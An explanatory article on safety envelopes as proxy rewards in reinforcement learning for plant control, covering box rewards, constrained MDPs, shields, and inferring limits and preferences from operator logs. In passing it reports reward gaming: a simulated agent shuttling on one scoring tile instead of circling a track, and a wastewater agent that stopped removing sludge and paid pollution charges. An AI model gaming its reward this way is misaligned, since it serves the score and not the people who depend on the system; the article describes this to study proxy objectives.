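# Safety envelopes as stand-ins for human preferences in reinforcement learning

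## What it means to replace preferences with a safety envelope

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to control a system by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers and companies have applied it to chemical processes, water treatment, robots and simulated power plants. Ideally the score would reflect what the people who run and depend on the system want, but nobody can write that down in full, so designers score something they can measure. In industrial control, an obvious candidate is a safety envelope, the set of system states that people treat as acceptable, often an allowed range for each measured quantity. Some envelopes come from an engineer's calculation or a regulator's rule. Others come from records of how human operators ran the system, on the assumption that they kept it where they wanted it.

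### The agent, the tank and the reward

A hypothetical plant has a heated buffer tank that stores hot liquid between two stages of a process. Operators have kept the tank between 60 and 75 °C, at 68 °C on average. The operator log is a computer record of the temperature, the flow through the tank's pump and every change the operators made to the heater and the pump.

Now an agent takes over. Once a minute it reads the state $s$ (the temperature and the flow) and picks an action $a$ (a heater setting and a pump speed). The tank's next state depends partly on chance, because the incoming liquid may be colder than usual. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar teaching example, in which turning the coolant up takes a process from medium to low temperature with 90% probability and leaves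 it at medium with 10%. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

After each action the agent receives a reward $r$, a single number. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Because outcomes are partly random, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen. Textbooks call this set-up a Markov decision process. Process engineers often minimise costs instead, as Bloor and colleagues do, which changes only the sign of the objective.

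The reward is the agent's only information about what matters. If two policies have the same expected return, the training objective ranks them equally, even if every operator would prefer one of them.

The true objective is what the people concerned want from the system, including what they have never stated. For the tank, it probably includes liquid hot enough for the next stage, a tolerable energy bill, a pump that lasts, and other things nobody would think to mention until they went wrong. The proxy reward is the measurable signal that designers train the agent on in place of the true objective.

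The simplest envelope is a box constraint, which sets a separate lower and upper limit for each variable. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, writes it for a state $x$ with $n$ measured quantities as

$$X_{\text{box}} = \{\, x : a_i \le x_i \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n \,\}$$

For the tank, this means 60 ≤ temperature ≤ 75, together with a minimum and a maximum flow. The temperature limits don't depend on the flow, so the acceptable states form a rectangle on a chart of temperature against flow. Goodall also allows sloping boundaries, which can make the maximum acceptable temperature depend on the flow, and forbidden regions inside the outer boundary.

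### Three uses of an envelope

The most direct use is to make the envelope $E$ the reward. The agent earns 1 for every step inside and 0 for every step outside:

$$r_{\text{box}}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in E \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Some designers instead penalize leaving the box, for example with a reward of 0 inside and −1 outside. This only subtracts 1 from the reward at every step, so both versions rank all policies in the same order over runs of equal length. Making the penalty grow with distance from the boundary separates small excursions from large ones, but the reward is still flat inside. With a reward of 1 inside the box and $\gamma$ = 0.99, a tank agent that never leaves gets a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, whether it holds the tank at the operators' average of 68 °C, holds it at 74.9 °C, or swings between 61 and 74 °C all day.

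A designer who cares where in the box the system sits has to add that preference to the reward separately. In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, Rastgoftar (2026) does this for a simulated aircraft. The "safety box" allows 8,000 metres either side of a cruising altitude of 35,000 metres, with similar margins for speed and flight-path angle. Outside the box, the agent receives a fixed penalty, a further penalty that grows with distance, and a bonus for getting closer. Inside, a different formula expresses preferences that a plain box reward would leave out, by penalising any deviation from the nominal cruise, large control inputs and abrupt changes of command.

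Another use keeps some other reward, such as a low energy bill, and turns the envelope into a cost with a cap. This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a formalism that *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits to work by Altman in 1999:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

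The agent maximises expected return while keeping expected total cost at or below $d$. This limit is also a threshold, but on accumulated cost rather than on any one measurement. The cost $c$ can be 1 outside the envelope and 0 inside, or it can depend on the distance to the boundary, as *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

The formula limits only the expected cost, so a policy can offset a long violation on one day by staying in range on others. Suppose the tank's cost is 1 for every minute out of range, with no discounting within a day, and $d$ is 10 minutes a day. A policy that stays in range for nineteen days and spends 200 minutes outside on the twentieth averages 10 minutes a day and satisfies the constraint. Goodall judges such guarantees unsuitable for highly safety-critical work, and Bloor and colleagues call them typically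 insufficient for most engineering systems. Bloor and colleagues instead require the state to stay within its limits at each time step with probability at least $1 - \delta_t$.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) uses a cap of this kind to train an agent that controls a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. The agent is rewarded mainly for matching the power that the grid requests, and it incurs a cost of 1 whenever either of two temperatures in the secondary cooling circuit crosses its limit. The algorithm multiplies each cost by a weight $\lambda$, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises the weight while the agent exceeds the cap. Fixing the weight turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a penalised reward, so the team could compare the two directly. The agent violated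 the limits for 37% of the running time with a fixed weight of 0.1, 9% with 0.2, 0.33% with 0.4, and 0.15% with learned weights. How well a fixed penalty enforces a limit therefore depends on its weight. These figures come from a simplified model of the reactor. When the team moved an agent to a detailed physical simulation, the agent's commands began to oscillate as one temperature neared its limit.

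The third use leaves the agent's reward alone and puts a filter, or shield, between the agent and the plant. The filter passes the agent's action through when it judges the state safe enough and otherwise hands control to a simple, trusted backup controller:

$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is recoverable} \\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

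In Goodall's version, whether a state is recoverable depends on what would happen if the agent took its next action and the backup controller then acted for a fixed number of steps. The state is recoverable if, with high enough probability, the system would stay inside the envelope throughout and reach a region where the backup controller can hold it indefinitely. The filter therefore has to step in before the system reaches the limit. If the tank is at 74 °C with the heater fully on, waiting for 75 °C would be too late, because the heating element stays hot after the power goes off. The guarantee assumes that someone has already supplied the backup controller and worked out the region where it can hold the system.

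Rastgoftar also uses a filter, but it enforces different limits. Before each choice, his system removes any of twenty possible actions that would break a hard limit on heating, load or speed, or lead to a state with no safe action left. The aircraft may leave the "safety box" and return. So an envelope's name is a poor guide to its function, and one has to look at where the design uses it.

### Which uses replace preferences

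One way to tell whether a safety envelope fully replaces preferences is to remove it and see what the agent still has to maximise. With a box reward, nothing is left, because the envelope was the entire account of what people want. With a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) or a filter, the agent still has a reward that somebody specified by other means, and the envelope only limits where the agent may pursue it.

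A penalty added to another reward is a common case that falls somewhere in between. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) reports that practitioners in process control mostly handle constraints through penalty terms, although methods for constrained learning exist. The agent can then trade staying inside the envelope against earning the main reward, as Sun and colleagues' agent did at a weight of 0.1.

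Even a strict limit can replace preferences, though less visibly. Suppose the tank agent is rewarded for a low energy bill, and a filter holds the tank between 60 and 75 °C. The cheapest permitted temperature will usually be close to 60 °C, and the agent will settle there. If the operators had a reason for running the tank at 68 °C, neither the reward nor the envelope reflects it. When the main reward covers less of the true objective, more of that objective depends on the envelope alone.

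### Why engineers choose envelopes

Engineers have good reasons to replace preferences with a safety envelope. An operator or an inspector can read "between 60 and 75 °C" and object to it, which nobody can do with the thousands of weights in a neural network. Checking compliance afterwards only requires comparing each reading with its lower and upper limits. With filters, as Goodall stresses, the proof of safety depends on the backup controller, which can be a simple linear rule, so nobody has to verify the learned policy. Envelopes also take less of people's time than asking them to judge the agent's behaviour. A plant with thirty measured variables needs sixty numbers, and many of them are already in the alarm settings or the operator log.

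Industrial plants also operate within limits already. *Real time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a chemical reactor whose inlet and outlet pressures must stay within a set safe range, and says that reinforcement learning in its original form has no natural way to handle such a requirement. Conventional controllers can handle it. According to *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, safety-critical industries rarely accept an agent that controls equipment directly. Most installations pair the agent with a conventional controller, which preserves existing safety certifications and suits older plants.

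### Limits that people state and limits inferred from logs

In water treatment, plant operators help set the limits on a learning agent. RLCore, a Canadian company, sells agents that adjust chemical dosing, pumping and aeration. Its engineer Revan MacQueen described the procedure on a podcast of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), summarised in Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025). Before an agent goes live, RLCore works with the plant's operators to define hard limits on variables such as chemical concentrations, pump speeds and equipment stress. The agent then tunes the process inside those limits, and the operators can take over at any time. RLCore's *Safety Guardrails* also lists a cap on how far the agent may move a setting in one step, alarms for the operators and an off switch.

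RLCore's guardrails limit how the agent pursues a separate reward, which operators specify as its own input, according to the company's *Deployment & Integration*. At the drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, the agent's goal is to cut chemical costs while keeping water quality high. RLCore's own figure for the saving is 13%.

Logs of past operation can still play a part when a safety envelope replaces preferences. RLCore's founders said that RLTune, which the company launched in June 2026, starts from a year or two of historical data and so learns indirectly what the operators used to do (WaterWorld, *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*). They added that the agent would miss some things an operator knows, such as that the load on the plant will rise on the day of a big football game.

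Other designs derive the limits from past operation. *HOFLON* (2025), a method for starting up plants and switching them between product grades, fits a model of the safe operating envelope to historical data and requires the agent to stay within the combinations of state and action found in that data. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) builds a "safety corridor" by finding the states most similar to the current one in a database of successful operation, averaging their control inputs, and using the average to restrict what the controller may do next.

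Suppose the tank's operators say "never above 80 °C, because the lining softens". That limit comes with a reason, and the operators can be asked about it. The 60 and 75 °C in the log are only the lowest and highest temperatures that occurred. Perhaps 75 °C was as high as the operators dared to go, or as high as the heater could go, or perhaps nobody ever needed a higher temperature. The log would show the same numbers in all three cases, so a program doing constraint inference, the estimation of unstated limits from demonstrations or other human feedback, can't tell from those numbers which case it is in.

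The first question about any such system is whether its envelope captures what people want. The second is what an agent will do when it optimises the envelope, since it may find ways of scoring well that no operator would have considered. *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning Based WRRF Control Optimization* describes a simulated wastewater agent, trained on a cost formula with no envelope, that virtually stopped removing sludge, the largest operating cost, and paid the charge for pollution instead.

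## How limits are inferred from operators' records

### Minimum, maximum and percentiles

The simplest way to infer an envelope from an operator log is to find the lowest and highest logged value of each variable and use them as the limits of a box constraint. If $x_{t,i}$ is the reading of variable $i$ at time $t$, the limits are

$$a_i = \min_t x_{t,i}, \qquad b_i = \max_t x_{t,i}$$

The example tank's 60 and 75 °C are limits of this kind. The method needs only the log, and it assumes that the operators found every logged state acceptable. One faulty sensor reading of 140 °C would raise the tank's upper limit to 140 °C. To avoid this problem, an engineer might set the limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles, the values that 1% and 99% of the readings fall below. In a year of one-minute readings, this discards more than three and a half days of readings at each end, including any rare events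 that the operators handled well.

Percentile limits on many variables can together exclude much of the log. Each variable stays within its own range for 98% of the logged time, but if thirty variables moved independently, all thirty would be in range together only $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, of the time. The envelope would then exclude almost half of the log used to build it. Plant variables tend to move together, which reduces the effect, but it's worth checking how much of the log falls inside the finished envelope.

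Decision trees produce similar limits. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, a 2023 paper, extracts rules from recorded human driving, and each rule is a list of lower and upper limits. Part of one rule requires one variable to be between 219.6 and 500 and another to exceed 344.91. A tree can have several branches, so it can produce several boxes, while taking the minimum and maximum of each variable produces only one.

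### Inferring limits from the reward that people gave up

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to distinguish states people avoided from states they never had a reason to visit. They assumed that the analyst already knows the reward the demonstrators were pursuing. If people repeatedly pass up reward they could apparently have collected, an unstated constraint is a likely explanation.

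The method needs a model of the system, the reward, and a set $D$ of demonstrated trajectories, where a trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run. It assumes that demonstrators usually choose well but sometimes don't, so that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward $R(\tau)$. A candidate constraint $C$ is a set of forbidden combinations of state and action. The likelihood of the demonstrations under $C$ is

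$$P(D \mid C) = \prod_{\tau \in D} \frac{e^{R(\tau)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau} e^{R(\tau)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$$

where $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids everything in $C$ and 0 otherwise, and the sum in $Z(C)$ runs over every trajectory that is possible in the model. A constraint that forbids a demonstrated trajectory makes the likelihood zero. Any other constraint leaves the numerators unchanged and can only shrink $Z(C)$. The best explanation is therefore the constraint that rules out the most rewarding trajectories that nobody took.

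Suppose the tank's operators can run a shift at 62, 68 or 74 °C, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 respectively because cooler shifts have lower energy bills. The log contains ten shifts, all at 68 °C.

| Forbidden setting | Probability of one shift at 68 °C | Likelihood of all ten shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.00000077 |
| 74 °C | 0.269 | 0.0000020 |
| 62 °C | 0.731 | 0.044 |
| 62 °C and 74 °C | 1 | 1 |

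Forbidding 62 °C multiplies the likelihood by about 57,000, because operators who want a low bill should have chosen that temperature if it were allowed. Forbidding 74 °C multiplies it by only 2.6, because they would rarely choose 74 °C even if it were allowed. The same ten shifts are therefore strong evidence for a lower limit and weak evidence for an upper one. Both inferences assume that the reward is right; if the operators also cared about something the reward leaves out, the method will treat that preference as a forbidden temperature.

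Forbidding everything the operators didn't do always gives the highest likelihood, as in the last row, so the method needs a stopping rule. Scobee and Sastry start with no constraints and repeatedly forbid the one state, action or feature that rules out the most remaining probability without ruling out a demonstration. For any number of additions, this procedure rules out at least 63% of the probability that the best possible set of that size would. They stop when the next addition would improve the fit by less than a chosen amount. They measure fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted behaviour is from observed behaviour.

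For the tank, forbidding 62 °C reduces the divergence from 1.41 to 0.31, and forbidding 74 °C as well reduces it to 0. With the stopping value of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, the algorithm would forbid both temperatures. With a value of 0.5 it would forbid only 62 °C, so whether it infers an upper limit depends on the stopping value the analyst picks.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room to a fixed goal, with an obstacle on the floor. They first learned the reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and forbade three that were free. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on one diagonal move because an agent heading for the goal would almost never have made that move anyway.

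A plant rarely has records comparable to the empty floor, from a period when the same operators worked without the limit in question. The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so a single logged shift at 62 °C would prevent it from inferring a limit that forbids 62 °C. Its likelihood formula is exact only for deterministic systems. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to systems with random outcomes, and its algorithm also estimates how much risk the demonstrators were willing to take.

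### Learning the constraint and the policy in turn

Checking candidate constraints one at a time works for a small grid, but not for a plant with thirty continuous measurements. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of candidates with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$. Its output is close to 1 when an action looks permissible in a state and close to 0 when it looks forbidden, so $1 - \zeta$ can serve as a cost. The method still needs demonstrations and a known reward, and it adds a cap on cost and a simulator in which a policy can practise. It alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and changing the constraint to separate that policy from the experts:

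```
set the constraint network ζ and the policy π at random
repeat for a fixed number of rounds:
    train π to maximise the known reward
        while keeping its expected cost under the cap
    run π in the simulator and record its trajectories
    repeat for a fixed number of updates:
        raise ζ along the experts' trajectories
        lower ζ along π's trajectories
        nudge ζ towards 1 everywhere
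        stop early if ζ has moved too far since π was trained
return ζ and π
```

The two opposing updates come from the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \operatorname*{mean}_{\tau \in D} \, g(\tau) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\tau \text{ from } \pi} \, g(\tau)$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the gradient of $\log \zeta_\theta(\tau)$. Moving the weights in this direction raises the network's score for the trajectory $\tau$ fastest.

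The first term averages over the experts' trajectories and the second over the policy's own. If the tank's agent is rewarded for a low energy bill, an early policy may let the temperature fall to 50 °C. The operators never let it get that low, so training lowers the network's score for 50 °C, and the next policy has to keep the tank warmer. Where the policy and the operators behave alike, the two terms cancel. The nudge towards 1 makes the network less likely to forbid more than is needed to explain the demonstrations.

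Anwar and colleagues tested the method only on simulated experts. In one test, agents were supposed to circle a track and earned 3 points for each golden tile they drove onto. An agent trained on the points alone moved back and forth on one tile and outscored the experts, who circled the track. An agent trained with the constraint inferred from the experts also circled the track. In other tests, the method recovered an invisible wall from the movements of a four-legged robot, and the team then reused the constraint for a differently shaped robot and for one with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as experts. Constraints from two simpler methods prevented every violation in the reuse test, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint.

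When a constraint and a penalty explain the demonstrations equally well, the main reason to infer the constraint is that it can be reused when rewards change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two routes in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The short route earns 10 but passes through a state that the longer route, which earns 9, avoids. The experts always take the longer route. A penalty of 1.5 on the state explains this, since it reduces the short route's value to 8.5. If the longer route later earns only 8, an agent with the penalty switches to the short route, while an agent with a constraint still avoids the state. Whether the agent should still avoid it depends on why the experts did.

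The policy has to practise in a simulator between updates, which is a practical obstacle for plants. Anwar and colleagues named plant controllers as a case where even a basic simulator is hard to build, and left learning from logs alone to future work. The updates can also conflict when the policy and the experts visit the same states. According to the survey, this slows training and can lead the network to misclassify safe states. The survey describes a 2024 method by Peng and Billard that identifies states that are reliably off limits before training the classifier.

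### Convex hulls of whole policies

All these likelihood methods require someone to write down the demonstrators' reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) dropped that requirement in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their method assumes that every demonstration is safe and that the demonstrators share the same constraints, though they may have different goals. It also assumes that each constraint limits a weighted sum of measurable features, such as temperature and flow.

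The method describes each demonstrated policy by one point, the expected discounted total of each feature over a whole run:

$$f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Multiplying these totals by $1 - \gamma$ turns them into averages, which are easier to read. The method then computes the convex hull of the points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, and permits any policy whose point lies inside it.

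Policies inside the hull are safe because costs average in the same way as features. Take two safe policies with expected costs $J(\pi_1)$ and $J(\pi_2)$, both at or below the cap $d$. Mix them by following $\pi_1$ for an entire run with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise. The expected cost of the mixture is

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \lambda J(\pi_1) + (1 - \lambda) J(\pi_2) \le \lambda d + (1 - \lambda) d = d$$

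The same holds for every constraint and for mixtures of any number of policies. It also holds for any other policy with the same average features as a mixture, because the cost depends only on those averages.

Suppose one crew safely runs the tank at an average of 60 °C with a flow of 10 litres a minute, and another safely runs it at 75 °C with a flow of 20. A box around the two points allows any temperature from 60 to 75 °C with any flow from 10 to 20, including 75 °C with a flow of 10, which nobody ever ran. The hull of the two points is the straight line between them. It includes the halfway point of 67.5 °C and 15 litres a minute, but at 75 °C it allows only a flow of 20.

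A third safe crew at 60 °C and 20 litres a minute would widen the line into a triangle. The triangle's sloping edge corresponds to the constraint

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{temperature} - \text{flow} \le 30$$

Both original crews score exactly 30, while 75 °C with a flow of 10 scores 40, so the triangle still excludes it.

These points are averages over whole policies, not single states of the tank. A policy that spends half its time at 45 °C with a flow of 5 and half at 90 °C with a flow of 25 also averages 67.5 °C and 15 litres a minute, so its average lies inside the hull. The proof holds when the cost is a weighted sum of the features, but no weighted sum of temperature and flow can express "too hot above 80 °C". Adding a feature that equals 1 whenever the temperature exceeds 80 °C and 0 otherwise solves this, because the feature's average is the share of time spent above 80 °C. Lindner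 and colleagues included such features for crashes and for leaving the road in their driving tests.

Likelihood methods such as Scobee and Sastry's permit unfamiliar behaviour unless there is good reason to forbid it. Lindner and colleagues instead forbid any policy outside the hull, because the demonstrations don't prove it safe. They show that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints would make every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe.

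That guarantee requires a lot of data. In a simulated road junction, the method needed about 200 demonstrations from computer-generated drivers before its policies earned high rewards. When the optimiser found no policy inside a small hull, the car defaulted to standing still before the junction. The team also derived a formula for how many recorded runs of each policy are enough to estimate its averages. For two crews, two features, four constraints and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives more than 500 runs per crew to keep the error in total cost below 1, on a scale up to 100, with 95% confidence. An operator log would also have to record which crew, or which way of working, produced each run.

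### Tests on highway traffic

Inferred constraints are hard to check against real people, because nobody knows what constraints the people were following. To get around this, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined real traffic with artificial demonstrations. They cut HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, into 3,041 short scenarios. In each scenario, an agent drives one car among recorded vehicles. The demonstrations came from agents trained to obey a known limit, either a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or a minimum distance of 20 metres to other cars. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method recovers a limit that researchers imposed on software, not one that human drivers set for themselves.

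The team chose the limits partly for convenience. A recommended two-second gap would be about 60 metres at typical speeds in the recordings, but agents that had to keep 60 metres, or even 40, often drove off the road to do so. Speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second failed because many cars were already going faster when their scenario began.

| Method | Runs that broke the speed limit | Runs that broke the distance limit | Reward before any violation (speed, distance) |
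|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty added to the reward | 14% | 19% | −19.3, −17.0 |
| Binary classifier | 33% | 33% | −0.3, 3.8 |
| Maximum entropy (the method of Anwar and colleagues) | 31% | 41% | 1.0, 2.2 |
| Variational (a range of possible constraints) | 24% | 31% | −0.9, 4.6 |

The penalty method broke the limits least often, but it drove off the road far more often than the other three methods. With those three, between a quarter and two fifths of runs broke a limit that every demonstration had stayed within. The results come from three random seeds and vary widely between them, so they are weak evidence about which of those three methods is best.

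In a separate test in small grids, most of the methods produced policies that closely matched the experts', but the constraints they inferred differed markedly from the true ones and were usually too large. An inferred constraint may therefore be a poor description of what the experts avoided. The team also added random actions to the demonstrations in a robot simulation, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. The learned policies broke the constraint more often as that share rose. Operator logs also contain mistakes, which are usually unlabeled.

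Other studies used the same highway recordings. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) inferred a distance limit that depends on speed. The limit was 60 to 80 metres between the centres of two cars at 20 metres per second and 125 to 150 metres at 40, which is roughly three to four seconds of travel at either speed. Two other methods in the comparison matched this at the lower speed but required 160 to 180 metres at the higher one. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the user choose how confident the inferred constraint should be. At 70% confidence, it reports fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods on the set-up of Liu, Luo and colleagues.

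The 2024 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues lists 18 methods for inferring constraints, 12 of which assume demonstrations that cover the task in full. The other six work with partial coverage, one of them by using people's preferences. Liu, Xu and colleagues also stress that different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well, so more computation can't determine which one is true. Researchers choose between them by rules such as preferring the smallest constraint.

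HOFLON and the "safety corridor", the two plant designs from 2025, keep a controller close to logged operation but don't infer why operators avoided everything else.

### Choosing the cap

Most of these methods estimate only the cost function $c$ of a constrained Markov decision process, not the cap $d$. Scobee and Sastry forbid states, which amounts to a cap of zero. Anwar and colleagues take the cap as an input and set it to a very small number, because their network never outputs exactly 1 and no policy could meet a cap of zero. The hull gives both the cost function and the cap. In the tank example, the edge of the triangle gives a cost of two thirds of the temperature minus the flow, and a cap of 30.

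Doubling both the cost $c$ and the cap $d$ leaves the constraint unchanged, so a cap means little unless the scale of the cost is known. If the cost is 1 for each minute out of range, a daily cap of 10 allows ten minutes out of range a day, and an operator could agree or disagree with that limit. A cap of 10 on a cost learned by a neural network has no such interpretation.

Setting the cap at the operators' own time out of range fails if the envelope came from the same log. If the limits are the minimum and maximum logged values, the operators were never out of range, so the estimated cap is zero. If the limits are the 1st and 99th percentiles, each variable was out of range 2% of the time, or about 29 minutes a day. Both figures follow from how the engineer drew the limits and would be the same for careful and careless operators.

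Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, estimate the constraint threshold while the agent is running. After each action, their agent observes the reward, the constraint signal and a noisy reading of the threshold itself. It averages the readings over a window of recent episodes, which lengthens as training goes on so that the estimate can follow a changing threshold and still become more accurate. A cautious version of the method assumes the strictest threshold consistent with the readings, and an optimistic version assumes the loosest. Zuo and He prove that total violation grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the limit on total violation is therefore about ten times as high, and the limit on average violation per episode is about a tenth as high.

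Their method requires threshold readings, which a plant's log does not contain. The log records how long the tank spent above 75 °C, but not how much longer the operators would have tolerated.

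## What operators' past behaviour reveals about their preferences

### Six explanations for one limit

In the example log, the tank never gets hotter than 75 °C. At least six explanations fit that fact equally well, and an agent that takes over the heater should respond differently to each.

| Why the tank stayed at or below 75 °C | Should the limit bind an agent? | Where an engineer could check |
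|---|---|---|
| Hotter liquid would damage the tank or hurt someone | Yes, as long as the danger exists | Design calculations, accident records |
| An alarm sounds at 75 °C | Only if the alarm marks a real hazard | The reason on file for the alarm setting |
| A written procedure forbids it | Yes, until someone with authority changes the procedure | The procedure and its date |
| Habit | No, unless the habit has a forgotten reason | Differences between crews |
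| The heater can't heat the tank any further | No, but nobody knows whether hotter is safe | Heater settings when the tank was hottest |
| The next stage never needed hotter liquid | No, but nobody knows whether hotter is safe | Past requests from the next stage |

Other columns of the log can sometimes help distinguish between these explanations. If the heater was at full power every time the tank reached 75 °C, the heater probably set the limit. If the operators cut the power at 74 °C while the heater still had capacity to spare, they were probably avoiding something, though the log doesn't record what.

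An engineer who can't find out whether the 75 °C limit matters may decide to enforce it anyway, because an unnecessary limit makes the plant somewhat less efficient, while lifting a necessary one could destroy the tank. This is a sensible default for temperatures the operators never tried, but it assumes that everything they did below 75 °C was safe.

### Why observation can't separate preferences from planning

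More data would not settle the matter, according to a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved about human behaviour in general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which is how the person turns wants into actions. The planner includes every bias, mistake and false belief. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, so a pair $(p, R)$ explains an observed policy $\pi$ whenever

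$$p(R) = \pi$$

The theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The one-line proof uses the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer adds no information.

At least four pairs explain the tank operators' behaviour:

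| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly competent | Hot enough, cheap, safe | They want roughly what one would expect |
| Returns $\pi$ for any reward | 0 everywhere | They want nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action they take, 0 for any other | They want only to do what they did |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action they take, 0 for any other | They want the opposite and always choose badly |

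A box reward fitted to the log is a coarse version of the third pair, because the agent gets reward for being wherever the operators were.

The natural reply is that the first pair is the simplest, and that people should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply using Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K$ of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Take any pair $(p, R)$ that explains the policy. Running $p$ on $R$ produces $\pi$, so a program for the pair needs only a few extra lines to become a program for the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. For the third, with the greedy planner $p_g$ and the reward $R_\pi$, this gives

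$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the added lines. The absurd explanations are therefore always about as simple as the simplest one available. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how large each human bias is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short.

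Simplicity also can't determine the sign of a reward. If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, then so do the planner and reward with both signs reversed, and the second description is only slightly longer. An agent that had to allow for every reward could not guarantee a loss below half the worst possible, whatever policy it followed. This follows from a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here.

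Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it. These assumptions can't be learned from observation. Constraint inference already relies on one, that demonstrators usually choose well and err at random. Many such assumptions are uncontroversial. For example, nobody believes that the operators want the tank to burst, and that alone rules out the fourth pair.

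Operators' behaviour is harder to interpret when two reasonable explanations of it imply different preferences. Suppose running a shift at 62 °C instead of 68 °C saves 1 unit in energy costs but might chill the next stage, which would cost 20 units. Operators who put that risk at 10% expect to lose 2 units, so they stay at 68 °C. If the real risk is 1%, the expected loss is only 0.2 units, and by their own standards they should move to 62 °C. Another crew might know the real risk and stay at 68 °C because steady running is worth more than 0.8 units to them. Both crews produce the same log, but only the first would want an agent to lower the temperature.

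Researchers who question people directly can partly avoid this problem by influencing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied how people compare two short stretches of behaviour. Most algorithms assume that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward, but people may instead prefer the one with better decisions, even if it collects less. The same answer implies different preferences under the two assumptions. People trained to judge by one standard followed it closely, though less so on a new task. Rewording the question also helped in some settings. Neither method works on an operator log, because the operators have already made their choices.

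### When a wrong reward looks like a ban

Constraint inference assumes a planner and, in most methods, a reward. Liu and colleagues explain in their 2024 survey that many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations, so researchers simplify the problem by treating the reward as known.

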